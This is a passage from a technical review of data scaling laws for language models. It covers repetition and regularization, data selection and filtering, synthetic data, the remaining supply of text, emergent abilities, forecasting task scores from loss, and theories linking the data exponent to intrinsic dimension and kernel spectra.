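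These laws imply different ways to use computation when data is fixed. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended increasing epochs slightly faster than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues recommended larger models and fewer epochs when much computation is available, and tested this by training the model that each law predicted would be best. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the effective-data formula gave 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, while their own law gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. The larger model's loss was about 0.09 nats lower. Bryant proposes another law, which accounts for overfitting. Under this law, the best corpus gets smaller and the number of epochs rises as data becomes more expensive.

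### Getting more from a fixed dataset

The penalty for repetition depends on training settings such as weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and so discourages overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty constant by about 70%.

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go when data is fixed and computation is unlimited. They first took the usual approach of tuning the number of epochs and the model size, using 200 million tokens of web text. Increasing either one eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay for each model size, and the best value for the largest models was over 30 times the standard one. With this change, the loss fell steadily as models grew, which let them extrapolate the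 loss to an infinitely large model.

Kim and colleagues also trained ensembles, which are groups of networks that start from different random settings and average their outputs. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation, which they take from earlier theory, is that several different features of the data can each support a good prediction. A single network tends to learn one of these features, and separately trained networks learn different ones.

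| Method | Best loss on 200 million tokens (nats) | Data the standard method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 times |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.3 times |
| The same, with unlimited ensembles | 3.17 | 5.2 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was worth 3.75 times the data.

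These methods seem to move the data curve down without making it steeper. Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and all three methods gave data exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 and floors of 1.89 to 1.96 nats. If the exponents and floors are truly equal, the methods reduce the data needed by the same factor at every scale. But four dataset sizes spanning a factor of eight are weak evidence that they are equal, since a small error in the estimated floor could hide a difference between exponents.

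Work in 2026 has further improved data efficiency. The *NanoGPT Slowrun* benchmark fixes a sample of 100 million tokens and leaves computation essentially unlimited, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). Q Labs reported in March 2026 that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on ten times as much data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that strong weight decay also substantially lowers the loss of diffusion language models, and that strongly regularized diffusion and autoregressive models had comparable losses.

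### Choosing the best examples

A developer with more data than a training run can use might get better results by selecting examples than by sampling them at random. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, argued that good selection could make error fall exponentially with dataset size instead of as a power law, so that each fixed addition of data cuts the error by the same fraction.

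Their theory concerns a perceptron, a simple classifier that divides points into two classes with a flat boundary. The learner sees labelled points and tries to find the true boundary. Once its estimate is roughly right, most random points lie far enough from the boundary that it already classifies them correctly and learns nothing from them. A rough calculation shows how this produces a power law. If the current error is ε, the learner misclassifies only a fraction ε of random points, and each of those cuts the error by a small fixed proportion. The error therefore falls at a rate proportional to ε² per example, which gives ε ∝ 1/n after n examples. If the learner receives only informative points, the error falls at a rate proportional to ε, so it decreases exponentially with n.

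In the same calculation, finding one informative point takes about 1/ε draws from the pool, so the error still falls only in inverse proportion to the pool's size. This kind of selection saves training computation, but it does not reduce the size of the pool needed to reach a given error.

Sorscher and colleagues identified further conditions:

- The fraction of examples kept has to shrink as the pool grows. Keeping a fixed fraction leads back to the original power law.
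- The ranking of examples has to be very accurate. If the boundary used for ranking is 10 degrees away from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further gain. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%.
- The pool has to be large. With little data, the learner does better with easy examples, far from the boundary, than with hard ones.

Experiments on image classifiers supported these predictions. On three datasets, the error fell faster than a power law when the team selected hard examples from large pools. For photographs of house numbers, the error fell this fast when the ranking came from a network trained for 40 epochs, but not when it came from one trained for 4. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, most ranking methods worked poorly, and even with the best one the team could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. *Data pruning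 and neural scaling laws* (2023) argued, however, that methods that score examples individually generally fail when they keep 30% or less of the data, and so cannot beat the power law.

Selection has worked better for adapting models that are already capable. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) collects results for a language model given extra training on maths problems. The model scored 56.7% on a mathematics competition after training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and 53.3% after training on the full set of 59,000 they came from. On the hardest questions, however, a model trained on 1,000 examples scored 28.4% and one trained on a million scored 64.9%. Those two training sets came from different sources, so size was not the only difference between them. In the paper's theory, keeping only hard examples helps when data is plentiful and its labels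 are reliable, and more data is better otherwise.

### Filtering web text

For language models, selection usually means filtering web pages for quality, and the best filter depends on the amount of training computation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of a web corpus, and found that the best percentage to keep was about 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25, where C is the number of operations used in training. That gives 4% at 10²⁰ operations and 40% at 10²⁴. For models of a fixed size trained on more tokens, the best percentage rose much more gradually, so model size seems to matter more than computation alone.

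*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared training on unfiltered and filtered web text. The researchers took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used five standard filters to make five smaller versions, each keeping between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models of several sizes on all six versions for many epochs. The unfiltered text gave the worst results at low budgets, but it eventually gave the best results for models with at least 330 million parameters.

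Some of the discarded text evidently holds information that a large enough model can extract. When Mohri and colleagues added extra web documents with their words shuffled, a model with 330 million parameters reached a lower loss than it did without them, except with the largest amount of shuffled text, where the runs stopped too early to tell. The model may be learning which words tend to appear in the same document, since shuffling doesn't change that.

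Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would overtake training on RefinedWeb, a filtered version, only at a very large compute budget, about 10³⁰ operations. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so the estimate could be far off, but there are still good reasons to filter at smaller budgets.

Text from another domain can also make up for a shortage of data. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a training set of 84 billion tokens with Python code and saw no decline in average performance on 19 natural-language tasks. They suggested that doubling a dataset by adding code and then training for four epochs would be about as good as having eight times the original data.

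### Text written by models

Kim and colleagues found that training on a model's output can help, even though that output contains no facts about the world that were absent from the model's training data. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on their 200 million tokens, generated text from it, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the real and generated text. The new model did much better than the first, and matched the estimated limit of 3.43 nats of loss for a single well-regularized model of unlimited size. The best 300-million-parameter model trained only on the real text reached 3.57.

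Generated text helped more when the teacher was an ensemble of eight such models. The student reached a loss of 3.36, close to the ensemble's 3.32, and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage while needing an eighth of the compute to run. Kim and colleagues relate the gain from a single teacher to ensembling too, since the student combines what its teacher learned with what it learns from its own random start. If so, generated text helps a model use the real data more fully, as weight decay does, and should stop helping once the model has extracted what the real data contains.

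A milder way to vary repeated text is to split the same words into different tokens each time. Chai and Xiong found that this raised the loss by 0.01 bits per byte at 4 epochs but lowered it by 0.15 at 16. The variation made the text harder to learn from when there was little repetition, and reduced overfitting when there was a lot.

Generated text can also make models worse. In model collapse, each generation of models is trained on the output of earlier ones, so it repeats their errors and adds its own. Kim and colleagues credit the real text in their mixture with preventing this. Dohmatob and colleagues show, in theory and in experiments on ImageNet, that selecting the generated examples with a reliable judge is another remedy, because the judge adds information that the generator lacks. This may be why, as Villalobos, Ho and colleagues observed in 2024, synthetic data had reliably improved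 models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer.

### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), from the research group Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate of the remaining supply. It puts the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure excludes text too poor to train on and allows for several epochs of training. The paper predicts with 80% confidence that training runs will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

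The date depends on how developers train. If they balance model size and data for the lowest loss, the stock is enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which Villalobos and colleagues expected in 2028. But many developers overtrain, which means they train smaller models on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of 5 would bring the date forward to 2027, and by a factor of 100 to 2025.

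In 2022 the same group predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text by 2024, a date that proved too early. They had assumed a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. They later multiplied that estimate by 5 because carefully filtered web pages proved at least as useful as books and scientific papers, and by another 2 to 5 because of Muennighoff and colleagues' results on repetition. The second factor is now less certain, since repetition hurts large models more in the newer measurements, but stronger regularization reduces the harm.

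Late 2026 is at the start of the forecast range. Elon Musk and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever have said that training data has already peaked or run out, which OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders cannot easily check. But filtered text is clearly much scarcer than raw text. Mohri and colleagues point out that DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filtered corpus, holds 3.8 trillion tokens, while a model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion by Chinchilla's rule. Training on the corpus for four epochs would be equivalent to having about 14 trillion unique tokens, by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. Mohri and colleagues expect unfiltered text to outperform filtered text at a budget 20 times the one at which Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock of text to run out.

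### Brain recordings

Some scientific fields have always been short of data. Han, Gwon and colleagues (2025), in *DIVER-1*, trained models on electrical recordings from electrodes placed on or inside patients' brains. These recordings come only from people who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, and the number and positions of the electrodes vary between patients. The team assembled 5,310 hours from 37 people, while several earlier models had trained on only about 40 hours.

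Token counts can mislead in this setting because they depend on how finely the recordings are divided. The same recordings yield 1.27 billion tokens in one-second pieces and 12.7 billion in tenth-of-a-second pieces. Han and colleagues therefore varied the amount of unique recording, the number of people, the length of training and the size of the model separately, with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They found that adding unique recordings and training for longer improved the models more reliably than adding parameters did. They advise researchers with limited resources to collect more recordings first, then train for longer, and enlarge the model last.

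## Does lower loss from more data mean greater capability?

A data curve predicts loss, but people who forecast AI progress usually want to know which tasks a model will be able to do. The loss is an average over every token in the test text, and many tasks depend on a small share of those tokens. If one token in 10,000 requires arithmetic, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 2 nats to zero, its average loss falls by 0.0002 nats. That is a hundredth of the variation between random seeds that Kaplan and colleagues estimated.

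Average loss can also hide differences between kinds of text. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 transformers and tracked the gaps between each model's losses on different test sets. They found that these gaps followed different trends, even though the overall loss curve was smooth.

### Predicting a score in two steps

Many forecasters therefore predict the loss from the amount of data and the size of the model, then use a curve fitted to existing models to predict the task score from the loss. This second curve can be much steeper than the one used to predict the loss.

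Suppose a calculation has a 20-token written solution, and every token must be right. If the loss on each token is ℓ, the model gives the right token a probability of e^(−ℓ). It gets all 20 right with probability e^(−20ℓ) if errors on different tokens are independent. Suppose also that ℓ is 0.5 nats after training on a billion tokens and falls with a data exponent of 1/3. The loss can approach zero because the problem fully determines the solution.

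| Training tokens | Loss per solution token (nats) | Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.50 | 61% | 0.005% |
| 10 billion | 0.23 | 79% | 1% |
| 100 billion | 0.11 | 90% | 12% |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 10 trillion | 0.02 | 98% | 63% |

Each tenfold increase in data cuts the loss by 54%, but the pass rate stays near zero at first and then climbs steeply. On a test of 100 problems, the first model would almost certainly solve none and the second would solve about one. A researcher with only those two models would see little sign that the pass rate would later climb.

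The second step also magnifies errors in the first. At a trillion tokens, a forecast of ℓ that is 0.02 nats too high gives a pass rate of 25% instead of 37%, and one that is 0.02 nats too low gives 55%.

In real tasks, errors on different tokens are not independent, and the relevant loss is the loss on the solution, which can differ from the loss on the training corpus. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that losses vary between documents, and that a problem may resemble nothing in the corpus. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the overall loss predicts task scores.

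### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which scores jumped as scale increased. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and well above zero after that. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. These comparisons measured scale by computation rather than data, because many developers at the time trained all their models on the same number of examples, regardless of model size.

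Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. As in the worked example, an all-or-nothing score turns a smooth fall in loss into a jump. They tested this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict score but used many more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance.

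Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the cases appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the correct option highest.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that cross-entropy improved even among models that still scored near chance, but they noted that this did not let anyone predict the scale at which scores would rise. This objection still matters, because someone who needs a correct 20-step calculation cares how often the whole answer is right and gains little from knowing that the number of wrong tokens falls smoothly.

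Later researchers plotted scores against loss instead of model size. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on a fixed mixture of English and Chinese text. They varied the number of training tokens from 33 billion to 3 trillion and tested the models on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much data they had trained on. In those experiments, a given reduction in loss improved scores by about the same amount whether it came from more data or more parameters.

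On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and maths word problems in both languages), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities, gave a less clear result because it began to improve before the threshold. But it can improve without any gain in knowledge. For example, a model that replaces confident random guesses among four options with equal odds cuts its expected Brier score from 1.5 to 0.75.

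Two studies from 2025 also suggest that some jumps are real changes in the network. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* trained models of several sizes to recall and continue sequences. Larger models acquired these abilities after fewer examples, but nearly all sizes acquired them at about the same loss. On an addition task, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* compared networks that differed only in their random seed. The runs fell into separate clusters instead of spreading out evenly, even under a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

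The scoring rule therefore explains many of the reported jumps, but probably not all. Individual abilities can appear abruptly even when loss falls smoothly with more data, because the loss averages over many abilities. This happens in theories where networks learn the most common skills first.

### When equal loss means equal ability

The link between loss and capability is strongest when the training corpus stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier evidence that, on a fixed corpus, models with equal loss have equal capabilities even if they differ in architecture, training settings or how they split text into tokens. The link also seems to hold when researchers expand a limited dataset. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares several ways of doing this at several model sizes, and all the runs fall on a single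 curve of task performance against loss.

The relationship between loss and capability can change with the training corpus. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama. On questions about a conversation, one corpus seemed to give better scores at a given loss when loss was measured on web text, but the other did when it was measured on computer code. A developer who switches to a new corpus therefore can't assume that the old curve relating loss to score still applies.

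*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies another source of noise in multiple-choice scores. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and each of three wrong ones 0.20 gets the question right. If more training raises the correct option to 0.35 but one wrong option to 0.40, the loss on the correct answer falls, but the model now gets the question wrong. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of particular wrong answers as well as the right one.

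### How accurate are forecasts of task scores?

Lourie, Hu and Cho give the most pessimistic count. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough as loss fell to fit a simple law. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated, or showed no trend. The 39% applies to one set of models and tasks, and some of the failures depended on the set-up. Scores on a common-sense test had no consistent direction in the earlier study but followed a clean law in another study that used different models and a different number of answer choices. Scores on a reading test seemed to have no trend when the models' losses were close together, but showed one over a wider range of losses.

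Forecasts on selected tasks have been more accurate. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) uses small models to predict a larger model's loss on each task's answers, then predicts accuracy from that loss. The average error was 3.8 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, and 4.2 points for one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Predicting accuracy directly from model size and the amount of data gave errors of over 30 points.

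Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached the opposite conclusion about the one-step method. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted

−log Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

where Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. The worked example has the same form, since the negative logarithm of its pass rate is 20ℓ, which is a power law in data. A simpler version, in which accuracy depends only on computation, had an average error of 2.0 points across 12 benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues argue that two-step forecasts do worse because the errors of each step compound.

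However, their test was fairly easy. The largest models used at most 6.7 times as much computation as those used for the fit, and the team left out runs that scored within 5 points of chance. The result is therefore little evidence about tasks that every small model fails, which are the cases that worry forecasters most.

The Delphi models, a series from the open Marin project, provide a harder test. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reports that the developers registered a forecast of the largest model's loss in advance, using 300 times less computation than the model itself, and that it was accurate to within 0.2%. The choice of formula mattered even for loss. For the seven largest runs, *Meta Models* (2026) reports an average error of 0.018 nats for the developers' forecasts and 0.149 nats for a fit of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

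Accuracy was much harder to predict for the same model. The largest Delphi model solved 25.9% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard curve, fitted directly to the accuracy of models with up to a thousandth of the computation, underestimated this score by 13 percentage points. Adding models with up to a tenth of the computation reduced the error only to 12 points, because nearly all of them still scored close to zero.

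van Adrichem and colleagues got round this by making the problems easier. They showed each model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of tokens, and found that accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help. They then fitted one curve to both model scale and help, and extended it to large models with no help. The version with the stronger model came within 3 points of the true GSM8K score, using only the models with up to a thousandth of the computation. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The method needs a worked solution or a capable helper, so it is less useful for abilities that no existing model has.

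### Gains that the data curve leaves out

All these forecasts start from pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, for example with reinforcement learning. In this phase, the model attempts problems, and training makes rewarded attempts, such as those with a correct final answer, more likely. Models trained this way often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes more computation with each use.

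Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from this later stage. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds a clear speed-up in three of four measures of capability. On these three, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning and heavier computation per answer all spread within the same few months, so we can't tell from the trend how much each contributed. The three measures also focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, which suits reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, based on machine learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

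The essay *How well does RL scale?* attributes most of the gain to computation done when the model is used. In its example of the first reasoning models, reinforcement learning added about 1% to the cost of training and gave a small direct boost, while chains of reasoning about 30 times longer gave a much larger one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees that longer reasoning is often more efficient for tasks a model can already solve. But it argues that reinforcement learning also lets models solve some tasks that no amount of extra reasoning would have solved, and that little data has been published on its returns.

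Pretraining has also grown. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an outside analysis, estimates that the largest pretraining runs of 2026 use about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 2,000 times as many as Chinchilla's. Nobody outside the leading companies can say precisely how much of the gains of 2025 and 2026 came from pretraining and how much from later stages, but the later stages probably account for most of the acceleration in mathematics and programming.

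The split also depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pretraining computation. This boundary hardly moved between successive generations of models on four of six benchmarks, but it kept rising on competition mathematics. Models that had only been pretrained were already close to the boundary on a test that relies heavily on knowledge, but far below it on mathematics.

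Pretraining data still affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained language models with up to a billion parameters on chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss performed better after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 depending on the amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more pretraining tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared in a language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. But the best share of computation to use for reinforcement learning rose as total computation grew, from 5% to 32% for one small model.

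### What an exponent contributes to a forecast

If the corpus stays the same and the curve from loss to score is known, a forecaster can use the data exponent to calculate how much more data a given score requires. In the 20-token calculation, a pass rate of 50% requires a loss of about 0.035 nats per token. Reaching that loss takes 3 trillion tokens if the exponent is 1/3, 14 trillion if it is 0.28, and 1.4 trillion if it is 0.37. The last two exponents are both published estimates from Chinchilla's training runs, so a modest disagreement about the exponent changes the data requirement tenfold, even if the loss at a billion tokens is the same.

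Forecasters cannot use a data-scaling exponent to predict when developers will have a given amount of data, because that depends on spending and on the limited stock of text. Predicting the loss at which an untested ability will appear requires a separate curve for that task. The exponent also describes only pretraining, so a forecast of mathematics or programming ability based on the data curve alone would probably have been too low in 2025 and 2026.

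## Can smooth structure in the data explain the power law?

An explanation of the data exponent has to show why it is small and why it differs between text, speech and images. One family of explanations starts from the geometry of the data. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, but natural photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible combinations. Photographs of a cup from different angles and in different light vary with a handful of quantities, so they lie on a curved surface with few dimensions. Researchers call such a surface the data manifold, and its number of dimensions, d, the intrinsic dimension. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (Havrilla and Liao, 2024) cites estimates of about 20 dimensions for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and about 40 for ImageNet.

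### From distance to error

If D training examples cover a d-dimensional surface evenly, each has a patch with 1/D of the volume, and the patch is about D^(−1/d) across. This is also the typical distance from a new example to the nearest training example. Ten times as much data cuts this distance by 90% on a line, but by only 21% on a ten-dimensional surface.

A network has to infer the answers at points between its training examples, so its error depends on how far those points are from the nearest example. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) proved that the loss falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d), where D is the number of training examples and d is the dimension of the data manifold, if the network fits every training example exactly and the network's output, the true answer and the loss all have bounded rates of change.

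Realistic losses should fall faster than this bound. Squared error and excess cross-entropy both grow with the square of a small prediction error, which gives D^(−2/d). Many networks also consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so these networks compute piecewise linear functions. A linear piece can approximate a smooth curve with an error proportional to the square of the distance. Squaring that error gives the fourth power of the distance, or D^(−4/d).

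Sharma and Kaplan had already derived the exponent 4/d for model size in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020). They assumed unlimited data and argued that N parameters divide the surface into about N pieces. Bahri and colleagues applied similar reasoning to dataset size.

Havrilla and Liao proved a bound for transformers with a different exponent, 2/(d + 2), assuming only that the true function does not change faster than a fixed rate. The same exponent appears in classical statistics when the training answers are noisy. A learner then has to average over the examples in a patch of width h. Treating the answer as constant across the patch gives a squared error of about h², and averaging the noise over the patch's D·h^d examples leaves a further error of about 1/(D·h^d). These two errors are equal when h is D^(−1/(d+2)), which makes the total error about D^(−2/(d+2)).

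The choice of assumptions matters as much as the dimension, as a comparison of d = 8 and d = 40 shows.

| Assumptions | Exponent | Data needed to halve the loss, d = 8 | Data needed to halve the loss, d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss proportional to distance | 1/d | 256 times | about 1 trillion times |
| Squared error, constant pieces | 2/d | 16 times | about 1 million times |
| Squared error, sloping pieces | 4/d | 4 times | about 1,000 times |
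| Squared error, averaging over noise | 2/(d + 2) | 32 times | about 2 million times |

The 4/d rule gives exponents of 0.5 and 0.1 for these two dimensions, roughly the range that Hestness and colleagues measured. It could also explain why power laws hold over such wide ranges of dataset size. If text had 40 dimensions, the roughly 20,000-fold range of dataset sizes in the studies of Kaplan and Hoffmann would bring neighbouring examples only about 22% closer, and there is little reason to expect such a small change in spacing to cause a sudden change in behaviour.

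Sharma and Kaplan stress that 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent, because a function with a simple structure can be much easier to learn than its dimension suggests. If the function is a sum of separate parts, for example, a network can learn each part on its own, and the part with the most dimensions determines the exponent.

### Four regimes

The argument so far applies only to networks large enough to fit all their data. Bahri and colleagues treat this as one of four regimes, which differ in whether the dataset or the network grows and in how large the other is.

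| What grows | What stays fixed | What the loss approaches | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | A small network | The best loss for a network of that size | 1 |
| Network width | A small dataset | The loss of an infinitely wide network on the same data | 1 |
| Dataset | A very large network | The irreducible loss | Depends on the data |
| Number of parameters | A very large dataset | The irreducible loss | Depends on the data |

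They call the regimes with an exponent of 1 variance-limited and the other two resolution-limited.

For a small network with plenty of data, the exponent of 1 follows from nearly the same argument as the classical rate of 1/n. The trained parameters differ from their unlimited-data values by about 1/√D, and on average this difference affects the loss only through its square, which is about 1/D. The argument for width is similar. A network's random initial parameters make its output vary, and the variance shrinks as 1/width. Neither argument depends on the dimension of the data, because both need only a smooth limit.

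In the resolution-limited regimes, extra data or parameters let the network capture finer detail, not just remove noise around a fixed answer. The amount of data needed for each improvement in detail depends on d.

Bahri and colleagues measured exponents close to 1 in both variance-limited regimes, across many combinations of network, dataset and loss. They used networks with only about 1,000 parameters to measure the exponent for dataset size, and trained networks up to 11,585 units wide on 100 examples to measure the exponent for width. Practical networks rarely have such a large imbalance between parameters and data. Hestness and colleagues' fixed-size translation networks approached their plateau with an exponent of only 0.30 to 0.36, perhaps because even the smaller network had at most about eight training tokens per parameter in each language.

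### Learning patterns from strongest to weakest

A different calculation, for models with fixed features, gives similar exponents. These models compute a fixed list of patterns in the input, such as waves of increasing frequency, and training only sets how much each pattern contributes to the output. Extremely wide networks can behave this way because each parameter barely moves from its random starting value.

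The kernel spectrum is the list of these patterns' strengths, from strongest to weakest. Bahri and colleagues found that for random networks applied to images of handwritten digits, the strength of the i-th pattern falls roughly as i^(−(1+α)). This α is separate from the model-size exponent in the joint law.

Each training example provides one equation for the unknown amounts, so D examples can determine about D of them. The model learns strong patterns most easily, so to a first approximation it learns patterns 1 to D and misses the rest. If the true answer contains the patterns in proportion to their strengths, the remaining error is the sum of the tail:

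Σ_{i>D} i^(−(1+α)) ≈ ∫_D^∞ x^(−(1+α)) dx = D^(−α) / α

With α = 0.5, the patterns beyond the 100th have a total strength of about 0.20 and those beyond the 400th have a total of about 0.10, so quadrupling the data halves the error.

The sharp cut-off at pattern D is a simplification. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) and Maloney and colleagues (2022) solved models of this kind more fully and also found power laws whose exponents depend on the spectrum.

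The spectrum in turn depends on the geometry. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of waves with frequency below k grows as k^d, so pattern i has a frequency of about i^(1/d). A smooth model responds only weakly to high frequencies. If its kernel has t continuous derivatives, the strengths fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+t/d)). When they fall no faster than this, as is typical, α equals t/d, so α is again inversely proportional to the dimension.

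The exponent also depends on the task. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) gives the true answer its own spectrum. If pattern i accounts for a share of the answer proportional to i^(−(1+τ)), the data exponent is τ, up to a ceiling of 2(1 + α). An answer made up mostly of strong patterns is therefore quicker to learn.

The training method can change the exponent even when the data and task stay the same. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, proved that one-pass training of a linear model on noisy data gives a data exponent of α/(1 + α) instead of α. In one pass, the model learns each pattern at a speed proportional to its strength. After D steps it has learned only the patterns with strengths above about 1/D, which number D^(1/(1+α)) rather than D. The tail beyond that point is proportional to D^(−α/(1+α)). When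 α = 1, fitting noise-free data completely gives an exponent of 1, while one-pass training gives 1/2. Simulations by Lin and colleagues gave exponents of 0.49 and 0.34, where their theory predicts 0.50 and 0.33.

Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, interpret a slowly falling spectrum as redundancy in the data and derive a more general exponent, 2s/(2s + 1/b). Here the strengths fall as i^(−b), and s measures how smooth the true answer is relative to the kernel. The formula comes from balancing the error from smoothing the answer too much against the error from fitting noise. If the answer is spread across patterns as Lin and colleagues assume, the formula gives their exponent.

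Bi and Calhoun call this the "first rigorous mathematical explanation" of scaling laws, but they build on a standard bound from 2007. They write the spectrum as i^(−1/b), which contradicts their result. Their extension to transformers assumes that the network's kernel has a power-law spectrum, and their experiments use only artificial data.

### Tests on artificial data and images

Testing the geometric account requires data of known dimension. Sharma and Kaplan generated such data with random "teacher" networks that depended on between 2 and 19 inputs, then trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. They estimated the dimension, d, separately from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' final layer. Dividing 4 by the measured exponent gave almost exactly the estimated dimension. Bahri and colleagues ran a similar experiment on dataset size, with 2 to 9 inputs,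 and the exponents closely matched 4/d.

Sharma and Kaplan also tested less obvious predictions of the theory. When they added the outputs of a teacher with three inputs and a teacher with six, the data had roughly the dimension of both combined, but the exponent matched that of the six-input teacher alone. When they replaced squared error with the error raised to a power p, the exponent changed to about 2p/d, as the theory predicts. These results are strong evidence that the mechanism works when its assumptions hold.

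Results on real images are more mixed. For small classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, Sharma and Kaplan found that the exponent for model size agreed well with 4/d. The power laws themselves were less clear on three other image datasets. For dataset size, Bahri and colleagues describe the relationship between exponent and dimension on real images as "less clear" than in the teacher-student experiments.

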